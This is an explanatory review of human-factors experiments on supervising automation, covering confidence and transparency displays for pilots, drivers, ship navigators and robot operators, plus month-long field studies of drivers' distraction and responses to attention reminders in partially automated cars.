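Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can each cause a stall, but they require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make things worse. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches each. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed the icing condition, and nine had a command display that recommended a response.

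Each display helped when it was accurate. Inaccurate information did more harm when it came from the command display, and also when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

A simple calculation shows how reliable an aid has to be. Let following correct advice gain *g*, compared with flying unaided, and let following wrong advice cost *c*. Following the advice pays only when the probability that it is right exceeds

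*c*/(*g* + *c*).

The more harm a command display does when it is wrong, the more often it has to be right to be worth following. If a wrong recommendation does as much harm as a right one does good, the display has to be right more than half the time. If a wrong recommendation does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the display has to be right more than 75% of the time.

The formula also shows why an aid's average reliability can be a poor guide to when to follow its advice. Suppose wrong advice loses three units, right advice gains one, and the aid is right 80% of the time. A pilot who always follows it gains an average of 0.2 units per use. Now suppose the aid is right 95% of the time in half of the cases and 65% of the time in the other half, and a display shows her which half she is in. If she follows the advice only in the more reliable half, her average gain across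 all cases doubles to 0.4 units.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a confidence display with 30 instructor pilots. A neural network helped them detect and handle icing on 28 approaches in a motion flight simulator. Half of the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other half saw its current confidence and how that confidence had changed over time.

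Pilots with the updated reading had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which suggests they treated the advice as provisional. They even estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely than the pilots given the overall figure. In the experiment by Bagheri and Jamieson that Schuler reviews, an overall detection rate also failed to improve performance.

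This study is the best evidence for confidence displays, because the pilots were experienced, the task was realistic and the benefit was in safety rather than opinion. An updated confidence reading worked better than a fixed one. The study had no unaided group, so it doesn't show how much better the pilots did than they would have alone.

### Cruise control near its limits

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed, or at a set distance behind a slower vehicle. Its braking force is limited, and its sensor can lose track of the vehicle ahead. A driver who doesn't know how close the system is to either limit may take over too late.

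In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2007) designed a display to show drivers the limits of adaptive cruise control. It combined three quantities in a single graphic. Time headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the driver's own speed. Range rate is how fast the gap is growing or shrinking. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. The graphic changed shape with the state of the cruise control, so drivers did not have to combine the three numbers in their heads. The study then introduced two kinds of failure. In traffic, the situation required more braking than the system could supply, and in rain the sensor failed.

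An example with assumed figures shows what a driver could gain from such a display. Two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 45 metres apart. The front car brakes to a stop at 6 m/s². The cruise control in the car behind responds at once, but can brake at only 3 m/s². The last column shows how hard the following car would have to brake from that moment to stop in time.

| Seconds after the car in front brakes | Gap | Time to collision | Braking needed |
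|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5 m | 14.5 s | 4.0 m/s² |
| 2 | 39 m | 6.5 s | 4.4 m/s² |
| 3 | 31.5 m | 3.5 s | 5.1 m/s² |
| 4 | 21 m | 1.8 s | 6.8 m/s² |
| 5 | 7.5 m | 0.5 s | 15 m/s² |

A driver who has followed the display and acts at two seconds can stop in time with firm braking. If she responds only to a warning that sounds at three seconds, and takes a second to react, she needs emergency braking. By five seconds, no ordinary car could stop in time.

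A driver who was watching the road would have seen the brake lights anyway, so a limit display may be more useful for what she learns from it beforehand. If she has seen the system get close to its limit several times in ordinary traffic, she has learned how little braking it has in reserve. A warning that sounds only at the limit doesn't give her that experience.

Seppelt's dissertation, *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback* (2009), also argued that drivers need to see how the situation affects what the automation can do, so that they don't rely on it when it performs poorly or turn it off when it would do better than they would.

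Later experiments supported this view. For *Keeping the driver in the loop* (2019), Seppelt and Lee had 48 drivers use adaptive cruise control in a simulator. They first compared discrete warnings with continuous information about how close the system was to its limits. Drivers with the continuous information relied on the system more appropriately, understood it better and more often acted before a failure forced them to. In a second experiment, a display that combined visuals and sound worked better than either alone.

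The comparison with warnings favours continuous indicators over exception-based ones, but only if the display's reading changes as the system approaches trouble. It gives no reason to prefer a lamp that stays green until the system fails.

### A confidence reading that changed nothing

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) expected a confidence reading to help people use a ship's navigation aid. Earlier experiments had found that such information helped, including studies of automated cars by Beller and colleagues (2013) and Kunze and colleagues (2019). Pharmer and colleagues had 56 psychology students steer a simulated ship away from a collision in 40 short scenarios. The aid recommended a left or right turn in 32 scenarios and was correct in 24 of those. Half of the students also saw the aid's confidence as a percentage.

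The students who saw the percentage followed 75.3% of the turn recommendations, compared with 72.2% for those who didn't. The data were about three times as likely if the percentage had no effect as if it had one. Students who saw the percentage followed wrong recommendations 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the others. That difference was not statistically significant either, but a display that should expose weak advice should make people less likely to follow it, not more. The percentage also had no significant effect on how far apart the ships passed or how much the students trusted the aid.

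The reading did vary with the aid's real performance. Pharmer and colleagues had deliberately set it lower in the harder scenarios, where the aid made more mistakes:

| Confidence shown | Scenarios | Recommendations correct | Recommendations followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75–80% | 9 | 100% | 81% |
| 70–74% | 11 | 73% | 73% |
| 65–69% | 12 | 59% | 64% |

But the reading varied too little. It ranged over only 15 percentage points while the aid's accuracy ranged over 41, so a student could reasonably have taken a drop from 76% to 68% as unimportant. The reading was also never low enough to give a clear reason to reject the advice. With only two directions to choose from, a student should follow advice that is 65% likely to be right unless she is more than 65% sure of her own judgement.

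The pilots in icing, by contrast, could stall if they followed wrong advice, so a fall in confidence could easily mean the advice was no longer worth following. By the earlier formula, if wrong advice does three times as much harm as right advice does good, the advice is worth following only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A display that alternates between 84% and 76% can therefore be perfectly accurate without changing what the operator should do.

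The students may also have needed the reading less. They could see that two ships on a close course were hard to judge, and they received a score after every scenario. The two groups combined followed the aid less often in the harder scenarios, roughly in proportion to how often it was right. The pilots could not see inside the neural network, and an icing problem gives fewer visible signs of its difficulty. Students at home also had much less at stake than instructor pilots in a moving simulator, though a lack of motivation wouldn't explain why they followed the aid less when it was less accurate.

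An explanation before the task may have helped more. In another experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that the aid took the nautical rules of the road into account. These students followed 72% of its correct turn recommendations. In an earlier study without that feature, people followed 66% of turn recommendations. The students followed wrong advice 68% of the time, compared with 85% in the earlier study. However, the researchers had also changed the aid itself, and they were comparing students from separate experiments.

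### Seeing an error and looking for it

A confidence percentage doesn't show why a machine is uncertain, so a supervisor can't use it to check the machine's reasoning. A more transparent display might let her find mistakes herself. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested this with 193 people, who each chose between two uninhabited vehicles for 120 missions. An automated aid compared the vehicles on travel time, fuel and how easily others could detect them, then recommended one. Its information was accurate in 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others.

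All participants saw the aid's final score for each vehicle. Half also saw how the aid had calculated it, including which hazards, such as thunderstorms, it had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. The map showed the hazards and their true effects, so these participants could check the aid's calculation against it and find hazards that the aid had left out or miscalculated.

People made faster and more accurate decisions with the extra detail, and their workload was lower. People with the 65% aid had been rejecting good advice more often than people with the 90% aid, and the added detail eliminated that difference. But it did not make people with the 90% aid less likely to accept bad advice.

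Participants had everything they needed to catch the errors. On every mission, they also had to judge whether the aid's information was accurate and then learned whether they were right, which is a much stronger prompt to check than a warehouse worker gets. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check a reliable aid less. If so, a better explanation won't help, because people don't compare it with the map. A benefit is also harder to measure with the more reliable aid, since each participant saw only about 12 missions with inaccurate information, compared with 42 for the other aid.

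Gegoff and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a swarm of uninhabited vehicles in which transparency also made people's use of the automation more accurate. The effect did not depend on whether the automation was right 70% or 90% of the time. So transparency may or may not help less when a machine is more reliable, but a designer shouldn't count on transparency to cure complacency.

The wider literature mostly favours displays that reveal more of what an automated system is doing, why, or what it expects to happen. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on such displays. When people had to accept or reject the system's proposals, more transparency tended to improve their decisions, and no study found that it reduced accuracy. It also tended to help people who supervised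 a system and stepped in when necessary. Only two studies found a higher mental workload, in one case apparently because participants had more text to read.

The evidence was weakest for people who only monitored. Six of the 17 studies gave participants that role, and most of these did not measure performance. The packing worker is in a similar role for most of her shift, with nothing to approve or correct. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people without expertise in the task.

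In one experiment covered by the review, pilots checked automated flight plans less when the display was more transparent. They may have needed fewer steps because the display already showed the relevant information, or they may have trusted well-explained plans without checking them enough. The number of checks is consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to include some well-explained plans that were wrong.

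### Keeping eyes on the scene

Even a display that is accurate and easy to check takes time to read. While a driver looks at a gauge behind the steering wheel, she isn't watching the road, her main source of raw data.

van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger (2016), in *Supporting the changing driver's task*, compared three ways of keeping drivers informed. Thirty-seven people used a simulated system that drove by itself in traffic jams, and could browse the web on a tablet meanwhile. One version gave only sounds. Another added an icon behind the steering wheel that showed the system's state and the reason for a warning. The last version added lights instead. A blue light around the steering wheel showed that the system was working, and yellow or red lights at the edges of the windscreen showed where a hazard was. When the driver had to take over, the seat also vibrated.

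The researchers turned off the sounds and vibration at a motorway junction to compare the icon with the lights. Drivers noticed the alert in 19 of 23 cases with the lights (83%) and in 9 of 22 with the icon (41%). The icon's position probably explains part of the gap, since 13 participants complained that the steering wheel blocked their view of it. The icon contained more information than the lights, but more than half of the drivers missed it.

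The advantage did not carry over to emergencies. When drivers had to brake or swerve, they crashed in 20% of cases with the lights and vibration, 13% with the icon and 15% with sounds alone. These differences were not statistically significant, so they don't show that the lights were harmful, but there was no sign of a benefit. In another scenario, the car in front left the lane and the system could no longer steer. More drivers understood that they had to take over when they had the icon or the lights, but they took slightly longer to do it. Neither difference was significant.

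Van den Beukel and colleagues concluded that supervision and intervention benefit from different features. A supervisor with several seconds to react can use a light that directs her attention to a merging lorry. A driver who has to brake at once already hears an urgent warning sound, and more signals give her more to interpret and may startle her. Seventeen of the 37 participants said that the version with lights and vibration attracted their attention but was also annoying.

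Each person in the test also faced six situations that required intervention in about 45 minutes, far more than in ordinary driving, so nobody had long to get used to the blue light. Van den Beukel and colleagues warned that drivers could come to take continuous feedback as confirmation that the system was working, and so feel freer to do other things.

An experiment in the transparency review suggests that a separate display can distract operators in a control room too. Skraaning and Jamieson had licensed nuclear operators work with several kinds of transparent automation. When the researchers showed automatic activity beside the relevant plant components and made other changes, operators had a lower workload and responded faster. When an automated agent ran the whole plant and its activities appeared on dedicated screens, operators detected fewer deviations and made fewer checks. The automation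 differed as well as the display, so the screens may not be the only cause. But van de Merwe and colleagues thought operators may have struggled to watch both the plant and the agent, and that the extra screens drew their attention.

Signals that don't require reading can avoid some of this burden, which may be why Seppelt and Lee's combination of sight and sound worked better than the visual display alone. *Multimodal Feedback for Passengers of Automated Driving Vehicles* (Wald, 2024) describes three motorway studies, with 143 participants, in which the car tilted slightly to signal what it was about to do. The tilting helped drivers who had to monitor the car and made monitoring less demanding. Drivers who were free to do something else didn't need the signal and found it distracting.

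### When the confidence reading is wrong

In the ship experiment, Pharmer and colleagues made sure that the confidence reading fell when the aid was more likely to be wrong. A machine in service has to estimate its own confidence, often from the same data it uses to make decisions. If those data are misleading, both the decision and the reading can be wrong, as happened with the robot that mistook one aisle for another.

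Inaccurate information was especially harmful to the pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's study when the icing was unfamiliar, presumably because they had less experience to check the display against. A confidence reading may also fail in unfamiliar conditions, because conditions that are new to the operator are often new to the designers, who may never have tested whether the reading falls when it should.

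The pilot in the earlier calculation has learned that advice with a reading of 95% is right 95% of the time. Conditions then change and the advice is right only 65% of the time, but the display still shows 95%. She now loses an average of 0.4 units each time she follows the advice, and would lose nothing if she ignored it. A pilot who knew only the old 80% average might also have followed the advice, but would have had more reason to double-check it.

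Displayed confidence can also be too low. If the reading drops to 65% whenever the robot passes a reflective door, even though the robot handles the door well, the worker will open the camera view and find nothing wrong. After enough of these checks, she will probably treat low readings as false alarms and may ignore one at the loading dock, where it would be justified.

A limit display avoids part of this problem when the limit is physical. The driver can compare the gap on the display with the gap through the windscreen, and the brakes' maximum force doesn't depend on the system's confidence estimate. But the display still needs a sensor to measure the gap, and rain can disable the sensor when the driver most needs to know the distance. A gauge that goes blank when the sensor fails would at least prompt her to look back at the road. If it keeps showing the last good value, she has the same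 problem as the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, whose receiver kept showing a plausible position after losing its signal.

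## Experiments with people supervising robots

A driver can compare a gauge with the road ahead, but someone operating a robot from another room sees little except a screen. The operator is therefore less likely than a driver to notice when a confidence reading is wrong, but may get more use out of a correct one. Only a few experiments have tested confidence displays on people who supervise robots. Some measured whether people understood the display or trusted the robot, and others measured whether they made good decisions about when to step in.

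### Driving a robot that sometimes goes wrong

Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell and Carnegie Mellon University ran a series of experiments with a robot that could steer itself through a slalom course. The operator could leave it in autonomous mode or switch to shared control. The researchers gave her so much other work that she needed the autonomy to finish in time, and then made the robot less reliable for part of the run.

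Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, varied the timing of the robot's unreliable period. The drops in reliability changed operators' trust, how often and when they switched modes, and how well they thought they had performed. Trust was more closely related to the operators' own actions than to the robot's performance. This makes it harder to judge an indicator by its effect on trust, because an operator's trust may also change when she thinks she has driven badly.

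Operators in that experiment heard an audio message after each wrong turn, giving the total so far and the penalty. *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2012) reports that operators switched modes 400 times in the runs where reliability dropped, and that only 39 of those switches (about 10%) followed a warning. Operators mostly changed modes for other reasons, such as what they saw the robot doing or what the course required next.

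Among operators who switched after a warning, those who had let more warnings accumulate responded more slowly to the latest one (a correlation of 0.475). They also trusted the robot less (−0.40), yet spent more of the run in full autonomy (0.42). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people who face repeated failures can't tell the robot's mistakes from their own, and so settle for the easier way of driving. But greater use of autonomy could also have led to the extra warnings, because the unreliable periods affected that mode and an operator who used it more would have met more wrong turns. There were too few switches after warnings to tell which explanation is right.

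In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) tested an indicator of the robot's confidence, because a message about a wrong turn comes too late to prevent it. The indicator could show the operator that the robot was struggling while there was still time to take over. This study comes closest to directly testing whether a status indicator helps someone supervise a robot.

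Yanco reports in *Designing Robots for Humans* that 12 people drove the robot without the indicator and 16 drove with it. Of those 16, eight saw symbols with a meaning of their own and eight saw symbols without one. Everyone had to follow the correct path, avoid hitting objects, complete secondary tasks and finish as quickly as possible. Their pay depended on how well they did all of this, so they had a reason to use the autonomy when it worked and to take over when it didn't.

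People with the indicator made better choices about when to let the robot steer, but they trusted the robot no more and no less than people without the indicator. They also switched modes more often and had a higher workload.

An example with invented figures shows how supervision can improve while trust stays the same. Suppose the robot steers badly for three minutes of a ten-minute run, and an operator is willing to drive it herself for a total of three minutes. If she picks those minutes at random, she will cover only 0.9 of the three bad minutes on average. If an indicator shows her when the robot is steering badly, she can cover all three. She leaves the robot in charge for seven minutes either way and may report the same trust in it, in which case a study that measured only trust would show no effect from the indicator.

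Desai and colleagues also measured trust during the run as well as afterwards, and found that the usual questionnaire at the end did not capture the trust that operators lost when the robot became unreliable early on. Trust also had inertia, meaning that it lagged behind changes in the robot's reliability. For example, two operators might both rate their trust at 7 out of 10 when they finish, although one stayed at 7 throughout and the other fell to 3 in the first few minutes and slowly recovered. The final score would not show that the second operator may have spent half the run steering a robot that no longer needed her help.

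### How much the test can show

The comparison between people with and without the indicator is weak. With groups of 12 and 16, a study will usually detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, so this one could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust. The comparison between the two kinds of symbol is even weaker because each group had only eight people.

The groups also differed in age: people without the indicator averaged 37 years old, and people with it averaged 22. A gap that large would be unlikely if the researchers had randomly assigned people from one pool, and Yanco lists the two conditions as separate experiments. Younger operators may have had more practice with video games or been quicker to try another mode, which could explain some of the extra switching and perhaps some of the better choices. It is harder to see why being younger would raise the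 workload, so that finding may be less affected.

A report on the whole project to the US National Science Foundation, available through Grantome, differs on trust. It says the team found that status feedback "can improve trust" in a robot but increases the operator's workload. The project produced 19 papers, so this statement may refer to a different experiment or combine results from several. Both accounts say that feedback increases workload, but its effect on trust remains uncertain.

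According to the same report, operators trusted the robot more when the researchers reduced the operators' situation awareness. This is another reason not to treat a rise in trust as a sign of better supervision.

Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing, based on the results on workload and switching. The operator would then not have to read a symbol that usually means "carry on". But the experiment compared an indicator with no indicator and did not include one that appeared only during failures, so the advice is a reasonable inference that still needs testing.

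The advice also assumes that the robot can detect when it is failing. The cruise control experiments supported a continuous display that changed as the system neared its limits. A symbol with only two states, "working" and "not working", can't show how close the system is to its limits and may not be worth showing all the time.

These operators also had a more active job than most supervisors. They were driving, choosing modes and doing other tasks throughout the run, and they regularly had reason to intervene. The experiment measured the quality of their supervision by recording when they took control, but it did not test whether an indicator would keep someone alert beside a robot that had worked perfectly all day.

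### Reasons for a robot's advice

A robot can also show the reasons for an action it proposes, which may help a supervisor decide whether to allow it. Two US Army experiments tested this with a convoy of three vehicles: the participant's own vehicle, an uncrewed ground vehicle and a drone. A software agent called RoboLeader managed the convoy and suggested route changes to avoid possible dangers. The participant had to accept or reject each suggestion while looking for threats in the vehicles' camera views and answering a commander's questions.

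In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), each participant received 18 suggestions from an agent over three half-hour missions. Six were wrong, and participants could identify them from the map and the commander's messages without any explanation from the agent. For instance, the commander might report that a danger marked on the map had cleared, which meant the convoy should stay on its original route.

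The first experiment had three groups of 20 people. One group saw only the suggestion, another also saw a short reason, such as a possible roadside bomb, and the third saw the reason and how many hours ago the agent had received the information. The second experiment repeated this with 60 other people, but its map showed possible dangers on the alternative route as well as the current one, and its explanations were longer and showed how the agent had weighed each danger. The table gives the average results per person.

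| What people saw | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Good suggestions rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Map shows current route only** | | | |
| Suggestion | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 |
| **Map shows both routes** | | | |
| Suggestion | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 |
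| Suggestion and reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 |

In the first experiment, giving a short reason cut the number of wrong suggestions that people accepted by about two-thirds. The share of wrong suggestions they rejected rose from 46% to 81%, while the share of good suggestions they rejected rose only from 7% to 9%, so they had not simply become more suspicious of everything. With a reason, people can tell which message to check the suggestion against, which they can't do with a bare suggestion. For example, a person who reads that the agent wants to avoid a bomb can compare this with the commander's message that the road is clear.

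Adding the age of the information removed most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because the message did not indicate how old a report could be before it became unreliable. They also suggest that too much information can make people less involved in the decision. This second explanation fits the results less well, because the addition was only a few characters long and the group that saw it did not report a higher overall workload. That group also reported less time pressure than the group that saw only the reason.

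Another possibility is that the time stamp made the suggestion look well sourced. Trust was highest in the group that saw the time stamp, at 61.6 on a scale from 12 to 84, and lowest in the group that saw only the reason, at 54.4. The group that saw only the reason also made the fewest mistakes. The experiment can't show whether the time stamp led to mistakes by raising trust, but a designer who chose the display with the highest trust score would have chosen one of the worse ones.

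Wright and colleagues count each accepted wrong suggestion as complacent behaviour. These are commission errors. The experiment could not reveal the kind of omission error that a silent indicator causes, because the agent made a suggestion whenever the convoy approached a possible danger. Participants also had more time than a real convoy would allow, because the simulation paused after they acknowledged a suggestion until they had decided.

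A more serious objection to calling these errors complacent is that the researchers told participants in the first experiment that the alternative route was at least as safe as the original. Participants who believed this had little to lose by accepting even an unnecessary suggestion, and might sensibly have saved their attention for the camera views. That could explain why participants given no reasons for the suggestions accepted more than half of the wrong ones. But it doesn't explain the differences between the groups, because all three received the same instruction.

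### When people reject too much

The second experiment shows that accepting fewer wrong suggestions does not always mean supervising better. People who could see dangers on both routes accepted few wrong suggestions, whether or not the suggestions came with a reason. But they also rejected 26% to 32% of the good ones, compared with 6% to 9% in the first experiment, and made fewer correct decisions overall than the people who had seen less.

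Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Of the two groups that saw no reasons, the one with the fuller map accepted 2.25 fewer wrong suggestions per person but rejected 2.9 more good ones. That group did better only if accepting a wrong suggestion does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Rejecting a good suggestion can also be dangerous, for example when a supervisor rejects a detour that would have taken a convoy off a mined road.

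The two experiments used different people and somewhat different decisions, so this comparison is less reliable than those within each experiment. Wright (2016) similarly argues in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* that more information about the surroundings led people to reject more of the agent's suggestions, whether or not they saw its reasoning.

The explanations made no significant difference in the second experiment. People who saw a reason on screen accepted about one in six wrong suggestions, whichever map they had. Only people who saw no reason accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the fuller map. Reasons may therefore be most useful when a supervisor has limited raw data, because they direct her to the part that matters. A packing worker who can see only a map of the aisles might gain more from "rerouting because aisle four is blocked"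 than one who has a clear camera view of aisle four.

The convoy studies also give mixed evidence on whether questionnaires can predict complacency. In the first experiment, a scale meant to measure people's potential for complacency did not predict how many wrong suggestions they rejected. In the second, people with higher scores made worse route decisions. The scores accounted for about 14% of the variation between people, a stronger result than some earlier studies found.

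### Status, reasons and forecasts

Convoy supervisors had to make a decision each time the agent suggested a route. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) examined whether a display helps people with an earlier step, understanding what a robot is doing. Forty-five students watched a simulated ground vehicle, shown as a small icon, travel along a fixed path. Each student played a soldier who keeps the rest of the squad informed about the vehicle.

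One group saw only the vehicle's current status. Another also saw the parts of the terrain that would help or hinder it, which gave the reasons for its behaviour. The last group saw all of this plus a forecast of the vehicle's future state and how uncertain the forecast was. Boyce and colleagues expected each addition to help people understand the situation better.

The three groups did not differ significantly in workload or in how well they answered questions about the situation. On one questionnaire that students completed before and after the task, trust rose only in the group that saw status and reasons. Boyce and colleagues concluded that such displays could improve both trust and situation awareness. Their results offer some support for the claim about trust, but none for the claim about situation awareness.

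The students watched and answered questions, so the study measured understanding and trust rather than the quality of supervision. Whether or not a display improved their answers, the study does not show how it would affect a supervisor's decision about when to stop the vehicle.

Together with the convoy study, these results make trust look even less useful as a measure. In one experiment, people reported higher trust but showed no better understanding when they were given reasons, while in the other they made fewer errors and, if anything, reported lower trust. The two tasks were very different, but an engineer who saw only the trust scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion from at least one of the experiments.

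### Reports before the robot sets out

All of these displays require the supervisor's attention while the robot is moving. A robot could instead report its expected performance before it starts, and the supervisor would decide once whether to send it. Yanco describes a research project, SUCCESS, that aims to give machines this ability. The machines would assess their past, present and future performance, and their reports could range from a yes or no to an explanation.

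A hypothetical example shows how much an advance report could help if people acted on it. Suppose an operator driving by hand completes 80% of journeys, whether easy or hard. The robot alone completes 95% of easy journeys but only 50% of hard ones, and half of all journeys are hard. If the operator always sends the robot, it completes 72.5% of journeys, so she would do better to drive every time. If an accurate report identifies the hard journeys in advance, she can drive those herself and send the robot on the rest, raising the overall completion rate to 87.5%.

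Now let the report be right with probability *q*, for easy and hard journeys alike. The share of journeys that succeed becomes

65% + 22.5% × *q*.

This only exceeds the 80% she would achieve by driving every time if *q* is more than two-thirds. Below that, she would do better to ignore the report.

A robot's report predicting how a journey will go should add less to the operator's workload than the indicator that Desai and colleagues tested, because she reads it once, before the robot sets out, and chooses one mode. But it can't cover later changes, so if somebody then spills water by the loading dock, the report will still describe an easy journey. The operator might also watch less closely after a favourable report, which would make unexpected failures last longer. To test this, researchers would have to include journeys that go wrong after a favourable report and record how quickly operators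 notice.

### One person and many robots

RoboLeader was originally a response to another problem. People who manage several robots tend to have more work and a poorer grasp of the situation. With RoboLeader, the supervisor deals with one agent, which commands the robots. According to Wright and colleagues, a 2010 experiment by Chen and others found that the agent shortened missions but did not help people detect more targets. In a later study, giving the agent more autonomy did not always improve situation awareness or performance, and performance sometimes fell at the highest level of autonomy. These studies measured people's performance, but they tested the agent rather than any particular indicator.

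A simple model suggests how much a shared display could save. In the earlier example, a supervisor should look at a robot that fails once in 100 hours about every 14 minutes. If she has 50 such robots and must open a separate camera view for each, keeping to that interval means a look every 17 seconds. If one screen shows faults in all 50 at a glance, and a glance costs no more than a look at one robot, the best interval becomes

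*T* = √(2*k*/(50*rc*)),

or about two minutes. She makes far fewer looks, and a fault lasts one minute on average before she finds it instead of seven.

A panel of 50 lamps is more informative than a single lamp. If each robot's lamp is green in 99.9% of glances and the robots fail independently, a supervisor will see at least one lamp that isn't green in about 5% of glances at the panel, compared with 0.1% of glances at a single lamp. She therefore has more reason to keep looking.

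In the model, the screen reveals every fault, which a panel of lamps can't do. A supervisor with 50 robots has more chances to learn that the lamps miss some faults. The undetected failure that occurred once in 1,000 hours with the single robot in the earlier example would occur about every 20 hours across the fleet. She could find out about several in a month if she opens the right camera view or somebody on the floor tells her. But a faulty robot is also harder to find among 50, because the other 49 may be showing green too.

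### Lights on the robot's body

People without a screen can see a light on the robot, including people nearby who aren't responsible for it. *Analysing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, a paper about robots that work alongside people, describes research on sounds, lights and projected displays, and reports that such signals can improve operators' understanding and reduce their uncertainty about what the robot will do. But most existing studies cover normal operation, while industrial sites also have failed sensors, delayed communications and robots that leave their intended path.

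A worker may correctly say that a white light means "waiting for a response" and still fail to notice it while packing, or decide to finish the order first. Showing people a light and asking what it means can't detect either failure. Researchers would have to give them other work, stop the robot without warning, and time how long they took to reach it.

A light on the robot's body may have one advantage over a lamp on a screen, because a worker who looks at it also sees the robot and so gets some raw data. If the robot is blocking a fire door while its light is green, she can see both the light and the door. With only a green symbol on her screen, she would have to open the camera view to see the door. The advantage disappears once the robot turns into another aisle, where an indicator on her screen may be all she has.

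## How supervision changes over weeks and months of use

A packing worker will see her robot's light thousands of times, but most experiments have lasted no more than a few hours. Many of the longer studies concern cars with partial automation, which steers within a lane and controls speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. Like the packing worker, the driver supervises a machine, but she sits inside it and can see most hazards herself.

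### Four weeks with a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, ran two month-long studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The first, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), analysed 8,620 miles of motorway driving by 29 people who each borrowed a Volvo for four weeks. They could use its partial automation, Pilot Assist, whenever they liked. Cameras recorded how much of the time they spent on activities that occupied their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

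Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The table shows the share of driving time spent on these activities.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Between updates (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
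| After both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

The first two groups began cautiously and were distracted less often with Pilot Assist than when they drove by hand, but by the second fortnight they were distracted more often. The third group was distracted about a third of the time from the start. IIHS's public summary, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), states that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it, but omits the first two groups' cautious first fortnight.

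The evidence for a change over time is weaker than the mileage suggests. In the second fortnight, the middle group used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in total, so its 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes across ten people. One driver eating a meal could account for much of that. The increase was statistically significant in the middle group but not in the first. An earlier IIHS announcement, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, reported that signs of disengagement more than doubled over a month, but the study behind it used an earlier version of the first group's data, so it isn't independent support.

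The third group used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours, so its figures are more reliable. It also had the most conspicuous warnings, because the second update had added a picture of hands on a steering wheel, a change from amber to red, and tones that became more urgent if the driver didn't respond. Yet these drivers were the most distracted. The warnings may not be the cause, because the researchers had recruited people who drove more on motorways for this group and had emphasized the system's benefits more when training them. But the results give no reason to think that stronger warnings alone kept drivers attentive.

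### Answering the attention reminder

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) examined the warnings more closely in the second study, *Finding windows of opportunity*. They lent Tesla Model 3 cars for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Tesla's system, Autopilot, and received 3,858 attention reminders, about one every three miles.

Unlike a status lamp, an attention reminder shows what the car has inferred about the driver. These cars inferred attention from turning force on the steering wheel, so a driver who was watching the road with one hand resting lightly on the wheel could get a reminder, and a driver who was reading a message could stop it by nudging the wheel with her knee. The first reminder was silent and consisted of a small grey icon, a line of text and a flashing blue light on the central screen. If the driver did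 nothing, the icon turned red and the car began to beep, usually after about 15 seconds. Finally, the car slowed down and disabled Autopilot's steering for the rest of the trip.

Drivers stopped 98% of the reminders at the silent stage. The table shows how their responses changed.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
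| Average length of a silent reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The drivers got better at keeping the reminders from escalating, and the silent reminders ended slightly sooner. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took as long as before to put a hand back, but after the reminder stopped they let go again about a second sooner than in the first week.

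The last row of the table shows that the reasons for the reminders also changed. In the first week, most reminders went to people who had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor. The rest began with both hands off the wheel. Multiplying the rates by the shares gives a rough estimate of about 52 of these hands-off reminders per 1,000 miles in the first week and about 189 in the fourth. They more than tripled, while all silent reminders rose by 26%.

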